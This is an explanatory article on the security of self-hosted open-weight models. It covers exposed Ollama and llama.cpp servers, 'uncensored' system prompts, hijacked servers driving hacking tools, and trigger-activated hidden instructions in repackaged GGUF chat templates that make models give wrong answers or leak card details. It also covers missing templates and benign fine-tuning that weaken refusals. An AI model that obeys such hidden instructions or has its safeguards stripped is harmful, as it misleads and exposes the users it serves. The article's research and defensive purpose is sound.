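Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and anyone who finds the server can then use it because Ollama requires no password. Ollama also has a request that returns a model's details, including its system prompt, according to the *Show model information* documentation. Researchers could therefore read stored prompts without asking a model anything.

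Over 293 days of scanning, SentinelOne and Censys recorded 175,108 different machines in 130 countries that were running Ollama and reachable from the internet. Far fewer were online at any one moment. The scans detected 36% of the machines only once, while the 13% detected more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Home internet addresses also change from time to time, so the total may count some machines more than once.

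Scans at a single point in time give much lower numbers. The security company UpGuard (2025) put the number of exposed Ollama servers at around 20,000. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November 2026. Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, not just Ollama servers. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% of those endpoints required a login. These numbers can't be read as a rise or a fall without knowing how each team decided what to include.

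About 48% of the hosts in the SentinelOne study advertised tool calling, which lets a model call other software to run code or fetch data. SentinelOne takes this as a sign that operators are connecting their models to other systems, and it rates unprotected tool use as the most severe risk it found. The 48% is weaker evidence of such connections than it appears, because it counts hosts with a model that can request tools, whether or not that model can reach a database or mailbox. According to Ollama's guide to templates, adding a single element gives a model tool support, and in Ollama's API documentation, the program that sends a request also supplies the list of tools.

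The scan also found at least 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" prompts, which explicitly remove safety restrictions. A Reuters report on the study, republished by the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026), adds two figures missing from SentinelOne's own account. The researchers could see system prompts in roughly a quarter of the models they observed and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. Neither text explains how they made that judgement. The four figures below have different denominators, and the last is 7.5% of a quarter.

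| Figure | Unit | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 201, or 0.1% | Hosts with a standard "uncensored" prompt | 175,108 hosts |
| About 25% | Models with a visible system prompt | All models observed |
| 7.5% | Models with a prompt that could enable harm | Models with a visible prompt |
| About 1.9% | Models with a visible prompt that could enable harm | All models observed |

Taking 1.9% of the 175,108 hosts, or about 3,300, doesn't give the number of dangerous servers, because the average host offered three or four models and one host could hold several of the prompts. The 201 and the 7.5% also measure different things, since a prompt for composing scam letters could enable harm without being one of the standard texts that lift every restriction.

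The 1.9% is also a minimum, since it would be the true share only if none of the other three quarters of the models ran with such a prompt. If all of them did, the share would be about 77%. The true share is surely much closer to 1.9%, because many of those models probably had no system prompt at all, but the scan can't narrow the range further.

SentinelOne calls its count of 201 a lower bound because its method captured only prompts that servers returned on request. According to Ollama's API documentation, a program can send a system message along with a question, and that message overrides the stored one. A scan of stored prompts misses these messages. It also misses people who need no special prompt because their model's weights have been altered so that it no longer refuses. Anyone who keeps Ollama's default setting, which doesn't expose the server to the internet, is missed too, and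 that probably includes careful criminals.

### What a prompt can prove

An "uncensored" prompt shows that somebody wanted the model to answer everything, but that person may not be the server's operator. On an open Ollama server, strangers can add models as well as use them. Cornelißen reports that Rapid7 read the lists of models on the 7,675 servers it scanned and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them (54.8%). On 1,817 servers, the lists included models loaded from a bare IP address. Rapid7's scan came well after SentinelOne's, but strangers could have created some of the 201 prompts in the same way.

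Other prompts may have come with customised models, which Ollama lets people share. Someone who downloaded one for its fluent prose might never have read its system prompt. SentinelOne interprets the standardised wording as a repeatable pattern rather than isolated experiments. That seems right, but a few popular downloads could explain the pattern without 201 people each deciding to remove the safeguards.

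The study also does not show what anyone did with the prompts. SentinelOne reports no test of whether the models obeyed them and no record of what users asked. SentinelOne researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade told Reuters that people were clearly using the exposed capacity for many purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal", though the Reuters article mostly describes potential misuse.

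The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, a machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor, is less cautious. It presents the criminal exploitation of thousands of models as established fact and classes the study as an incident with realised harm, although by its own account the article it is based on describes no single incident. The monitor's hazard category would have suited the evidence better.

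*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which the security company Sysdig watched an outsider use an exposed Ollama server as the decision-making part of an automated hacking tool. The tool sent its own instructions with every request, so a scan of stored prompts would have found nothing. The instructions gave the model a narrow expert role at each stage of an attack and included repeated claims that the target's owner had authorised the test.

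Every target was a private practice system, and some of the addresses matched those used by a training site for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission. Clark concedes that the tool might have a legitimate purpose but points out that taking someone else's computing power is still illegal. The only clear victim was whoever paid for the server. By October there were reports of more direct harm. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

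### Role play on exposed llama.cpp servers

UpGuard came closer to observing how people use the models. In March 2025 it looked at servers running llama.cpp, another free program for open-weight models. About 400 were reachable at any one time. On 117 of them, strangers could read the latest text sent to the model through a debugging feature, despite strong advice in the program's documentation against enabling it on live systems.

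Most of the 117 were hardly in use. Fifty showed the same stock question for testing language models, and 44 had no recorded prompt. The longest prompts by far came from three chatbots set up for extended sexual role play. Each ran a different community-made model variant, not a large developer's original release.

Two of these chatbots were busy enough to study. UpGuard copied their visible prompts once a minute for 24 hours without sending any messages of its own. Removing duplicates left 952 messages, about 40 an hour, from 108 role-play scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved fictional children, some as young as seven. UpGuard could read sexual content that the models had produced, so this study, unlike the Ollama scan, is evidence that models followed such prompts.

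The material depicted no real child. UpGuard calls it repellent and possibly illegal, and argues that language models have made it trivial to create. According to WIRED's report on the study, excerpted by the AI Incident Database, UpGuard could not identify the services involved but thought they were probably small, perhaps run by individuals.

Five scenarios out of 108 is 4.6%, but all 108 came from two servers on one day, and UpGuard chose those servers because they were active. That percentage would be a poor estimate for role-play chatbots in general, let alone for open-weight models. The count of 108 is also approximate, because UpGuard distinguished scenarios by the first 100 characters of each message, so two with the same opening would have counted as one.

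The study also doesn't show how much the prompts contributed to the harmful output, because the operators had picked models that other people had already altered. The original Llama or Qwen models might have refused the same scenarios, in which case the altered weights mattered as much as the prompts. UpGuard was investigating data leaks and had no reason to test the original models.

### Controlled tests of tampering without training

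*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests safeguards directly. Many researchers have recently tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning on harmful data. The study's starting objection is that a person running a model at home may not need to fine-tune it, since other kinds of tampering require far fewer resources.

The researchers tampered with three open-weight models in two ways, neither of which involved training. One model was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Another, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, had safety built into its first round of training instead of added at the end. The last was Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard, designed to make the model useless if someone fine-tunes it for harm. The first method combined a malicious system prompt with a further manipulation of the text the model continues. The second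 suppressed refusals by interfering with the model's internal calculations.

On safety benchmarks, the rate of harmful responses rose substantially, and safeguards meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning proved brittle. The self-destructive safeguard was brittle because it reacts to changes in the weights, and a system prompt does not change them. The researchers recommend that developers test a model against tampering with its prompts, internal calculations and weights before releasing it.

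The result is weaker evidence about system prompts on their own, because the malicious prompt was always combined with another manipulation. The models also differ in size, maker and safety training, so a difference in results between two of them would not show which had the better safeguard. Yang and colleagues' medical study isolates the prompt's effect better, since a malicious prompt alone was enough to reverse Llama-3.3 70B's advice. But getting a model to give bad advice on an ordinary question may be easier than getting it to answer a question it has learned to refuse.

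Another ICML study, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, tested two attacks on open-weight models with added defences. The attacks needed few resources, and neither was a system prompt. They raised the attack success rate from under 10% to between 16% and 97% on three standard sets of harmful requests, so the defences still blocked most attempts in some tests but almost none in others.

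The closely related *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) offers the explanation that current safeguards make a model behave better by default but do not remove the harmful knowledge it picked up during its initial training. On this account, tampering without training mainly exposes what the base model already contains, and the developer's choice of training text matters a lot. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes including one of the attacks in the safety training, which lowered the success of both that attack and harmful fine-tuning.

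### Careless prompts

Most people who write system prompts don't want to remove safeguards, but they can weaken them by accident. The Mario example in Ollama's documentation is a single sentence that gives the model a character but sets no limits. That is fine for showing how the file works, but an operator who copied the pattern for a children's website would be relying on the developer's safety training to handle every hard question. If a child asked Mario how many of a parent's tablets were safe to take, the model might answer sensibly, or it might give a cheerful reply in character. The operator would have to test it to find out.

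A system prompt can also give a model too broad a role. A clinic might write "You are a senior doctor and can answer any medical question" to stop its chatbot from sounding timid. Taken literally, this also allows the chatbot to diagnose a patient from two symptoms or change a dose without an examination. The chatbot would have fewer occasions to improvise if its role were narrower, such as explaining the clinic's leaflets and passing everything else to a nurse.

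Personas need testing because their effects are hard to predict from the wording. An operator usually tests a new persona on the questions it was made for, but the trouble tends to come from other questions. Test results also go out of date when the model changes. An Ollama file names the base model on one line and sets the prompt separately, so an operator can switch to a newer model without changing the prompt, and the new model may respond to it quite differently. Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to a prompt that used to be safe.

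Sometimes a carefully written system prompt never reaches the model. If the clinic stores its limits in Ollama and then connects an app that sends its own short system message, the app's message replaces the stored limits. According to Ollama's guide, imported models also get a default template that passes on only the user's words and has no slot for a system prompt. In both cases the chatbot would still answer politely, so the clinic might assume its instructions were working.

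Scans are poor at finding mistakes like these. A search could match the standard wording of the "uncensored" prompts, but the problem with a careless prompt is usually a missing sentence, which a search can't match. The number of careless prompts is therefore unknown, and it could well be larger than the number of malicious ones.

### What operators can do

The simplest precaution is to leave Ollama on its default setting, which lets only the local machine reach it. If other people need access, the operator should put a login in front of it, because Ollama's local interface has none. Cornelißen warns that Ollama's example for Docker, a common tool for packaging software, opens the server to other machines, and that a block in the Linux firewall ufw does not help because Docker routes traffic around it. An operator can check whether the server is exposed by querying it from another network,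 such as a phone's mobile connection.

Operators should also compare the installed models with the ones their team remembers installing. If they can't explain a model, Rapid7 advises treating the whole server as compromised. Cornelißen recommends rebuilding the server and replacing any passwords or keys stored on it, because deleting the unexplained model is not enough. Allowing outgoing connections only to trusted sources makes it harder for a stranger to load a model.

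An operator can test a system prompt by running a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests with and without it, and repeating the test whenever the prompt or the model changes. Important limits also need to be enforced outside the model, for example with a filter on the replies or a gateway that rejects system messages from users, because models usually but not always follow their prompts.

Original developers can help, though they disagree about how much responsibility they have. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that labs are not responsible for every misuse downstream but have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harm and to supply tools and guidance. Meta declined to discuss its responsibilities and pointed to its protection tools for Llama. Microsoft said it assesses the risks of self-hosted and internet-exposed use before it releases a model. Operators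 can still ignore these tools and guidance. Finding someone to warn may also be difficult, because SentinelOne could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts.

### Users who need fewer refusals

Some operators remove restrictions for good reasons. A penetration tester needs a model that will discuss how an attack works, a content moderator needs one that will read and classify abuse, and a novelist may want help writing a convincing murderer. Default refusals can obstruct all of this work, and adding caution can make the problem worse, as it did in the *PsychoSafe* experiment. Despite its concerns, SentinelOne writes that open weights are not inherently problematic and allow research and flexibility that hosted services cannot match.

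The argument is strongest when the operator knows something the original developer could not. A hospital pharmacy knows that its users are pharmacists, so its prompt can allow questions about lethal doses, which a general chatbot should treat with care. A system prompt is also a fairly accountable way to grant such permission, because colleagues can read it and deleting it restores the earlier behaviour. Altered weights are much harder to inspect.

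That argument supports a specific permission for known users. It gives much less support to a standard text that lifts every restriction, and almost none once the server is open to the internet. The tool that Sysdig observed claimed authorisation in much the same terms an honest tester would use, and the model could not check the claim. The pharmacy can control who uses its server by requiring staff to log in, but if it exposes the same server without a password, anyone who finds the address can get the model's answers about lethal doses.

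## Hidden instructions in a repackaged model's chat template

The operators in the Ollama study could read their own system prompts, but someone who repackages a model can add instructions that the operator never sees. They do this by editing the chat template, the small program that turns each conversation into the text the model continues. This leaves the original developer's weights unchanged.

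### Why the file usually comes from a stranger

The compressed GGUF file that a user downloads, including its chat template, usually comes from someone other than the model's developer. *EvoCache* (2026), a study of faster ways to deliver models to web browsers, measured how common this is. It grouped the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face on 22 August 2026 by original model. Of the 100 most popular models, 61 came from at least two independent publishers, and these accounted for about three quarters of the downloads.

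Comparing whole model files from two publishers rarely helps a user detect tampering, because even untampered copies almost always differ. The researchers found 738 cases in which different publishers offered the same model at the same compression setting, and in 724 of them the publishers had no identical file in common.

Repackagers also strongly influence which models people use. 10a Labs found that other people had made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of one uploader's 192 refusal-removed models, and argues that application developers can't practically use a model at scale until someone compresses it. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, notes that such re-uploads are especially common for small, popular models. A clinic with one ordinary computer would probably choose a small, popular model.

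### What an altered template does

Templates in GGUF files are written in Jinja2, a programming language with conditions and loops. Legitimate templates use these features, for example, to list the available tools only when there are some. A malicious repackager can add a condition that inserts an extra instruction into the system part of the text only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. Fogel and colleagues did this with fewer than ten added lines, in templates that can run to hundreds. The phrase triggers a backdoor that requires no training, unlike one planted through fine-tuning data.

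Suppose the clinic's engineer downloads such a file, writes a careful system prompt and tests the chatbot on fifty routine questions. None of them contains the trigger phrase, so the altered template produces the same text as the original and the chatbot passes. Months later, a patient uses the phrase while asking about a dose. The model then receives the clinic's instructions along with an order to state a wrong dose. A filter on incoming messages would not catch that order, because the template adds it after the filter has run.

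In 2024 a researcher reported that a malicious chat template could run arbitrary code on computers using llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running models. The program's developers fixed the flaw by restricting what templates can do. That restriction doesn't block hidden instructions, because a template that adds them is only assembling text, as templates normally do.

### Eighteen models under four conditions

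Fogel and colleagues tested this attack on eighteen open-weight models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the original template and with an altered one, and with and without the trigger in the question. Each of the four conditions used 500 factual questions. The hidden instruction ordered the model to give plausible but wrong answers. These are the shares of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B:

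| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Altered template | 95.8% | 7.2% |

The altered template alone lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so an engineer who compared the two templates on ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong. The trigger alone lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. Together they lowered it by 88.8 points, which is 87.6 more than the sum of their separate effects. Across all eighteen models, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when both were present and changed by less than two points with either alone.

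The wrong answers were also hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with the original template correctly said a priest. With the altered template and the trigger, it said a doctor, just as fluently.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. When the address was to appear in plain view, nine of the eighteen models included it every time, and the smallest Llama did so 39% of the time. No model produced the address in the other three conditions. Both attacks worked on all four programs the researchers used to run the models, including Ollama and llama.cpp.

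The altered template gave the models no new ability, since they could already write plausible falsehoods. They would probably have obeyed the same instruction in an ordinary system prompt too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *BadTemplate*, a separate study of the same weakness. They could not change the templates of three closed models, so they put their malicious instruction directly into the system prompt. The instruction was to sort any text containing a trigger into the wrong category, and the models complied at least 91% of the time on every set of texts. The original developer therefore supplies a model that obeys system-level instructions, and the repackager adds the malicious instruction and hides it in the template.

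### Agents with tools

A hidden instruction can do more damage in an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two benchmarks of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. With the altered template and the trigger, attacks succeeded about 16% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark.

| Model | AgentDojo, attacked | Agent Security Bench, no attack | Agent Security Bench, attacked |
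|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

On Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B did what the attacker wanted in 17.2% of episodes even with the original template and no trigger, so the attack added only about 16 percentage points. On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger was below 1% for all three models.

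Qwen3-8B's low attack success rates probably overstate its safety. The researchers read its written reasoning in the AgentDojo episodes where the attack failed and found that it rarely refused the hidden instruction. In about 46% of the failures, its reasoning covered only the user's task. In another 28% it reached its output limit before taking any action, and in 15% it garbled the attacker's account number. A higher limit or a simpler instruction might well have raised the attack's success rate.

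Small differences in these results mean little. Without the trigger, Qwen3-8B completed 58.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks under the original template and 50.8% under the altered one. The researchers call a drop of this size negligible. The altered template adds nothing without its trigger, so the gap is probably variation between runs.

They also built two demonstrations. In the first, an agent based on Qwen3-14B shopped in a mock online store. The trigger was wording that appears on any payment page, so the user did not have to type anything unusual. The agent leaked a full set of invented card details to the researchers' own server. The researchers ran four trials that reached the checkout and three in which the agent only researched products, and it leaked nothing in those three. In the second demonstration, a coding assistant inserted a malicious script into a web page it was writing,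 and the script sent login data to the researchers. They ran five trials with the trigger and five without.

The demonstrations prove that the attack can work, but they include too few trials to show how often it would. An agent that leaked half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of not leaking in three trials. The better reason to expect no leaks without the trigger is that the model then receives the same text as it would from a template without hidden instructions.

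### Why obedient models were more exposed

The attack relies on the model following instructions, and the model cannot detect that the template added a system instruction without the operator's consent. A model that follows instructions more reliably should therefore also follow the hidden one more reliably.

The accuracy results mostly fit this explanation. Under attack, Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters answered 19.2%, 10.2%, 7.2% and 0.2% of the questions correctly, and the Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern. Larger models generally follow instructions better, though they differ in other ways too. Wang and colleagues found that their attack worked better on the three closed models than on six open ones, which they attributed to the closed models following instructions better.

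There are exceptions. Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly under attack, but in the other experiment it included the attacker's web address every time it was instructed to show the address in plain view. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, sorting product reviews, the attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters but only 35.6% of the time on a Llama model ten times as large.

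Fogel and colleagues also compared five models' attack results with their scores on SORRY-Bench, a test of how reliably models refuse forbidden requests. All five scored high on the test and were highly vulnerable to the attacks, which shows that a model can be good at refusing harmful requests from users and still obey a harmful instruction from its template. The comparison included no low-scoring models, so it can't show that vulnerability rises with the score, and the researchers don't claim that one causes the other.

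### What people have found on Hugging Face

In February, Fogel (2026) wrote in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, an account for his employer Pillar Security, that nobody yet knew how common altered templates were. Pillar first published the attack in July 2025 and sells a product that detects it, so it has a commercial interest in how common the attack is.

The best evidence so far is reassuring. For *Trust at Inference Time*, a report from the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson searched the roughly 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. He downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the template is stored. After removing duplicates and grouping similar entries, he inspected about 50 distinct templates and found nothing malicious. He concludes that the risk is plausible but that nobody appears to be exploiting it.

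His grouping may have been too coarse. Fogel and colleagues counted around 2,600 models with distinct templates in the same month, far more than 50. The two counts may be based on different definitions of "distinct", but a malicious template can differ from a benign one by only a few lines. If he grouped near-copies as the same template, he could have missed the change he was looking for.

A later audit, *Canary*, reports a different result, but its web page names no author. The audit covers 185,000 models and lists 24 dangerous templates. Twenty try to run code on the user's computer, like the flaw reported in 2024. The other four are behavioural, meaning they run no code but change what the model writes under certain conditions.

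The 24 findings need independent confirmation. The page claims zero false positives but also calls its findings "review prompts, not verdicts". The one behavioural template it names tells the model to insert a link without saying why. That looks malicious, but the repository's name contains "test", so the template may be an experiment. Researchers do upload such files, as Fogel and colleagues did briefly to test Hugging Face's scanners. Even if all four behavioural templates are genuine attacks, they amount to about one model in 46,000, and the number of people who ran them is unknown.

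### Checking a template before using it

A change to a template, unlike a change to the weights, is in plain text that anyone can read. Fogel advises organisations to compare a file's template with the original developer's before using the file. His team has published a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows every line that differs. The comparison has to use the template inside the file, because a repository's web page can display a different one.

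Most mismatches will be false alarms. When Hodgkinson compared the displayed templates with the embedded ones, the differences had harmless explanations, such as a repackager adapting the template to other software. A repackager may also have added tool support or copied an older template that the developer has since corrected. An engineer who finds a mismatch should therefore read the changed lines, and should not use the file if they contain a new condition on the user's words that the engineer can't explain.

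A hub that scanned every upload would face the same problem on a larger scale. If 4 of 185,000 models had malicious templates, a scanner that caught all 4 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 1,850 false alarms. Many models share a template, so removing duplicates would considerably shorten the list of flagged models.

Using another AI model to check templates for hidden instructions has worked poorly so far. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to review 40 altered templates five times each, and it flagged a problem in only 15 of the 200 reviews. It flagged no clean templates. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might do much better.

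Defences that act while an agent is running were also unreliable. Fogel and colleagues tried three that come with Agent Security Bench. The best one cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it made no real difference on Qwen3-8B, and the other two barely helped on any model. All three were designed to stop malicious text from outside sources such as web pages, whereas a template's instruction arrives with the operator's own instructions.

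Digital signatures could show who made a file, but not whether it is a faithful copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that developers sign the original weights, while users run a compressed version usually made by someone else, who could validly sign a malicious file. A stronger check is to repeat the compression and see whether the result is identical. None of the 198 selected repositories, which were among the most popular for GGUF files, recorded enough detail for this. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four of them, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly, so the check is feasible if repackagers keep better records. But the repackager also supplies the template, and repeating the process with a malicious template would produce an identical malicious file. Somebody would still have to compare the template with the developer's.

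The platforms have left this work to users. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, the company replied that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system and that it planned no immediate changes but would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, replied the same day it was notified, saying that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting what they download. The researchers later uploaded two malicious files, and both passed all of Hugging Face's automated checks.

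Hugging Face has a point that the template worked as designed, but it could still compare each embedded template with the original developer's and display any difference, without having to judge anyone's intentions. It already scans uploads for malicious code, and few of its users could read a template of several hundred lines.

### Templates that add protection

An operator can also use the template to make a model safer. Fogel and colleagues wrote a template that labels the user's message as untrusted and removes role markers from it, so that a user cannot pass off text as a system instruction. They tested it on seven models, with and without a system prompt telling the model to refuse dangerous requests. Each model received 100 harmless questions and 100 prompts that people had used to get around safeguards.

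The template and the prompt together raised the average refusal rate for malicious prompts by a reported 12.5 percentage points, from about 61% to 73%. Mistral gained 17 points and Llama 3.1 only 7, and Llama did better with either the template or the prompt alone than with both. The combination therefore needs testing on the model that will use it.

The models refused almost none of the harmless questions, but these were general-knowledge questions that any model would probably answer. This result doesn't show how the protected models would respond to a nurse's question about overdoses.

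### When the wrong template gets in by accident

The wrong template can weaken a model's safety even if it contains no hidden instruction. Developers teach refusals using conversations in a particular format, and the model can come to depend on that format. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ChatBug* by sending 520 harmful requests to four open models. They sent the requests in each model's correct format, without any of that format's markers, and in ChatML, a format developed by OpenAI. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

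| Model | Correct template | No template | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% |

Leaving out the template made every model more harmful. Using the wrong template had a much smaller effect, except on Vicuna, and Mistral gave fewer harmful answers with ChatML. Jiang and colleagues present the missing template as an attack by a malicious user. An engineer could cause the same fault by accident, for example by importing a model into Ollama and keeping the default template, which passes on only the user's words. The model might then answer requests that its developer had trained it to refuse, even though its weights were unchanged.

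Newer models still depend on the format. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that removing the template consistently lowered the safety scores of models that reason in writing before they answer. They also tracked one model during safety training. In the first 40 steps or so, it seemed to learn mainly to associate the template with safe answers. The gap between its behaviour with and without the template narrowed only later.

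Jiang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training the model further, but this made it perform much worse in general. Liu and colleagues had more success by training models to make the same decision whether or not they could see the template. This cut the loss of safety by up to 72% and preserved more of the models' reasoning ability than standard safety training did. Only the original developer, or someone willing to retrain the model, can apply such a fix. An engineer who just wants to run the model can instead send harmful requests through the finished application and compare its refusals with those of the original model in its correct format.

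## Ordinary fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights or adds new ones in an adapter, and Li and colleagues found that it can weaken refusals even when every training example is harmless. A wrong chat template leaves the weights unchanged, so an engineer who finds one can restore the model's original behaviour by replacing the template. Fine-tuning is also common, and *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) counted 49,982 models with a valid adapter file among roughly 835,000 on Hugging Face.

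### What fine-tuning rewards

Suppose the clinic has 2,000 old questions from patients, with good answers from its nurses. Each training example combines the system prompt, a patient's question and the nurse's answer. The training software gives the model the prompt and the question, then records the probability that the model assigns to each successive fragment of the nurse's answer. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that product. For an answer of three fragments with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the product is 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3.

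The software then works out whether raising or lowering each weight it may change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. If the three probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to about 1.3. The software repeats this for each small batch of examples, usually going through the whole dataset several times.

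Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the original weights, and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ for the system prompt, the user's message and the desired answer in example i.

The sum covers only the new examples. If no patient in the clinic's records asked for help poisoning a relative, no term in the sum depends on how the model answers that request. An update could cut the probability of a refusal from 99% to 60% without changing the loss, and nothing in the training would reverse it. The objective doesn't reward weakening refusals either. They weaken because the weights that produce the first words of a reply to a patient also produce the first words of a reply to a poisoner, and all 2,000 examples train the model to start helping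 immediately.

### Ten harmful examples, and then harmless ones

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues showed how large this side effect could be by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's API, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before and after training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of requests whose replies were rated 5, the most harmful.

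| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Each prompt stayed the same before and after training, so it can't have caused the rise.

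Training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents, and Llama 2 needed only five training updates. Alpaca and Dolly are popular general-purpose collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to answer questions about images. These datasets weakened refusals less than the harmful examples did, but a developer using them would have had no reason to expect any weakening. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the effect worse.

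Screening the data for harmful content would not have been enough. The researchers also wrote ten examples that contained no toxic content but trained the models to obey unconditionally. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged them. Training on these examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 and 72.1% in Llama 2.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) points out in a policy brief on this work that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The company behind an API can at least inspect the uploaded data and test the resulting model. When a clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computer, those checks happen only if the clinic does them.

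### The same weakness in newer models

Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals in chat models newer than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight such models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, the study's threshold for weakened refusals.

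Each model in the table had 15 adapters, three for each dataset, trained on 1,600 examples. The last column covers only the adapters that weakened refusals.

| Model | Harmful requests answered before | Adapters that weakened refusals | Harmful requests answered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% |
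| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2–35.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9% |

The remaining 18 versions had all their weights retrained, which weakened refusals more. The share of harmful requests they answered reached 84.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 70.8% for Qwen3 8B.

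The type of data mattered a lot. Among the first seven models in the table, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of its adapters, Dolly in 18 and a set of programming instructions in 15. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly did no damage, although the mathematics raised OLMo's rate by 23 to 35 points. The clinic could therefore probably train on exam questions without weakening refusals much, but its nurses' free-form replies look more like Alpaca. These counts cover only lost refusals, not the new harmful traits that some narrow datasets produce.

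### Why the model stops refusing

Qi and colleagues suggested that a fine-tuned model might forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might override it. A refusal rate can't show which explanation is right, so Cao and colleagues examined the numbers the models compute internally for each fragment of text. They fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to these numbers in each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

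At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it scored the harmful one higher more than 99.8% of the time, even in a Ministral model that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. In the models with weakened refusals, the probe did worse at the end of the chat template, just before the model begins its reply. It missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

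So the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, though these figures overstate how well the probe works. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which made them easier to separate. On requests from other collections, the probe kept a median of 84% of its original separation at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template. Cao and colleagues also do not claim that the change at the template causes the lost refusals.

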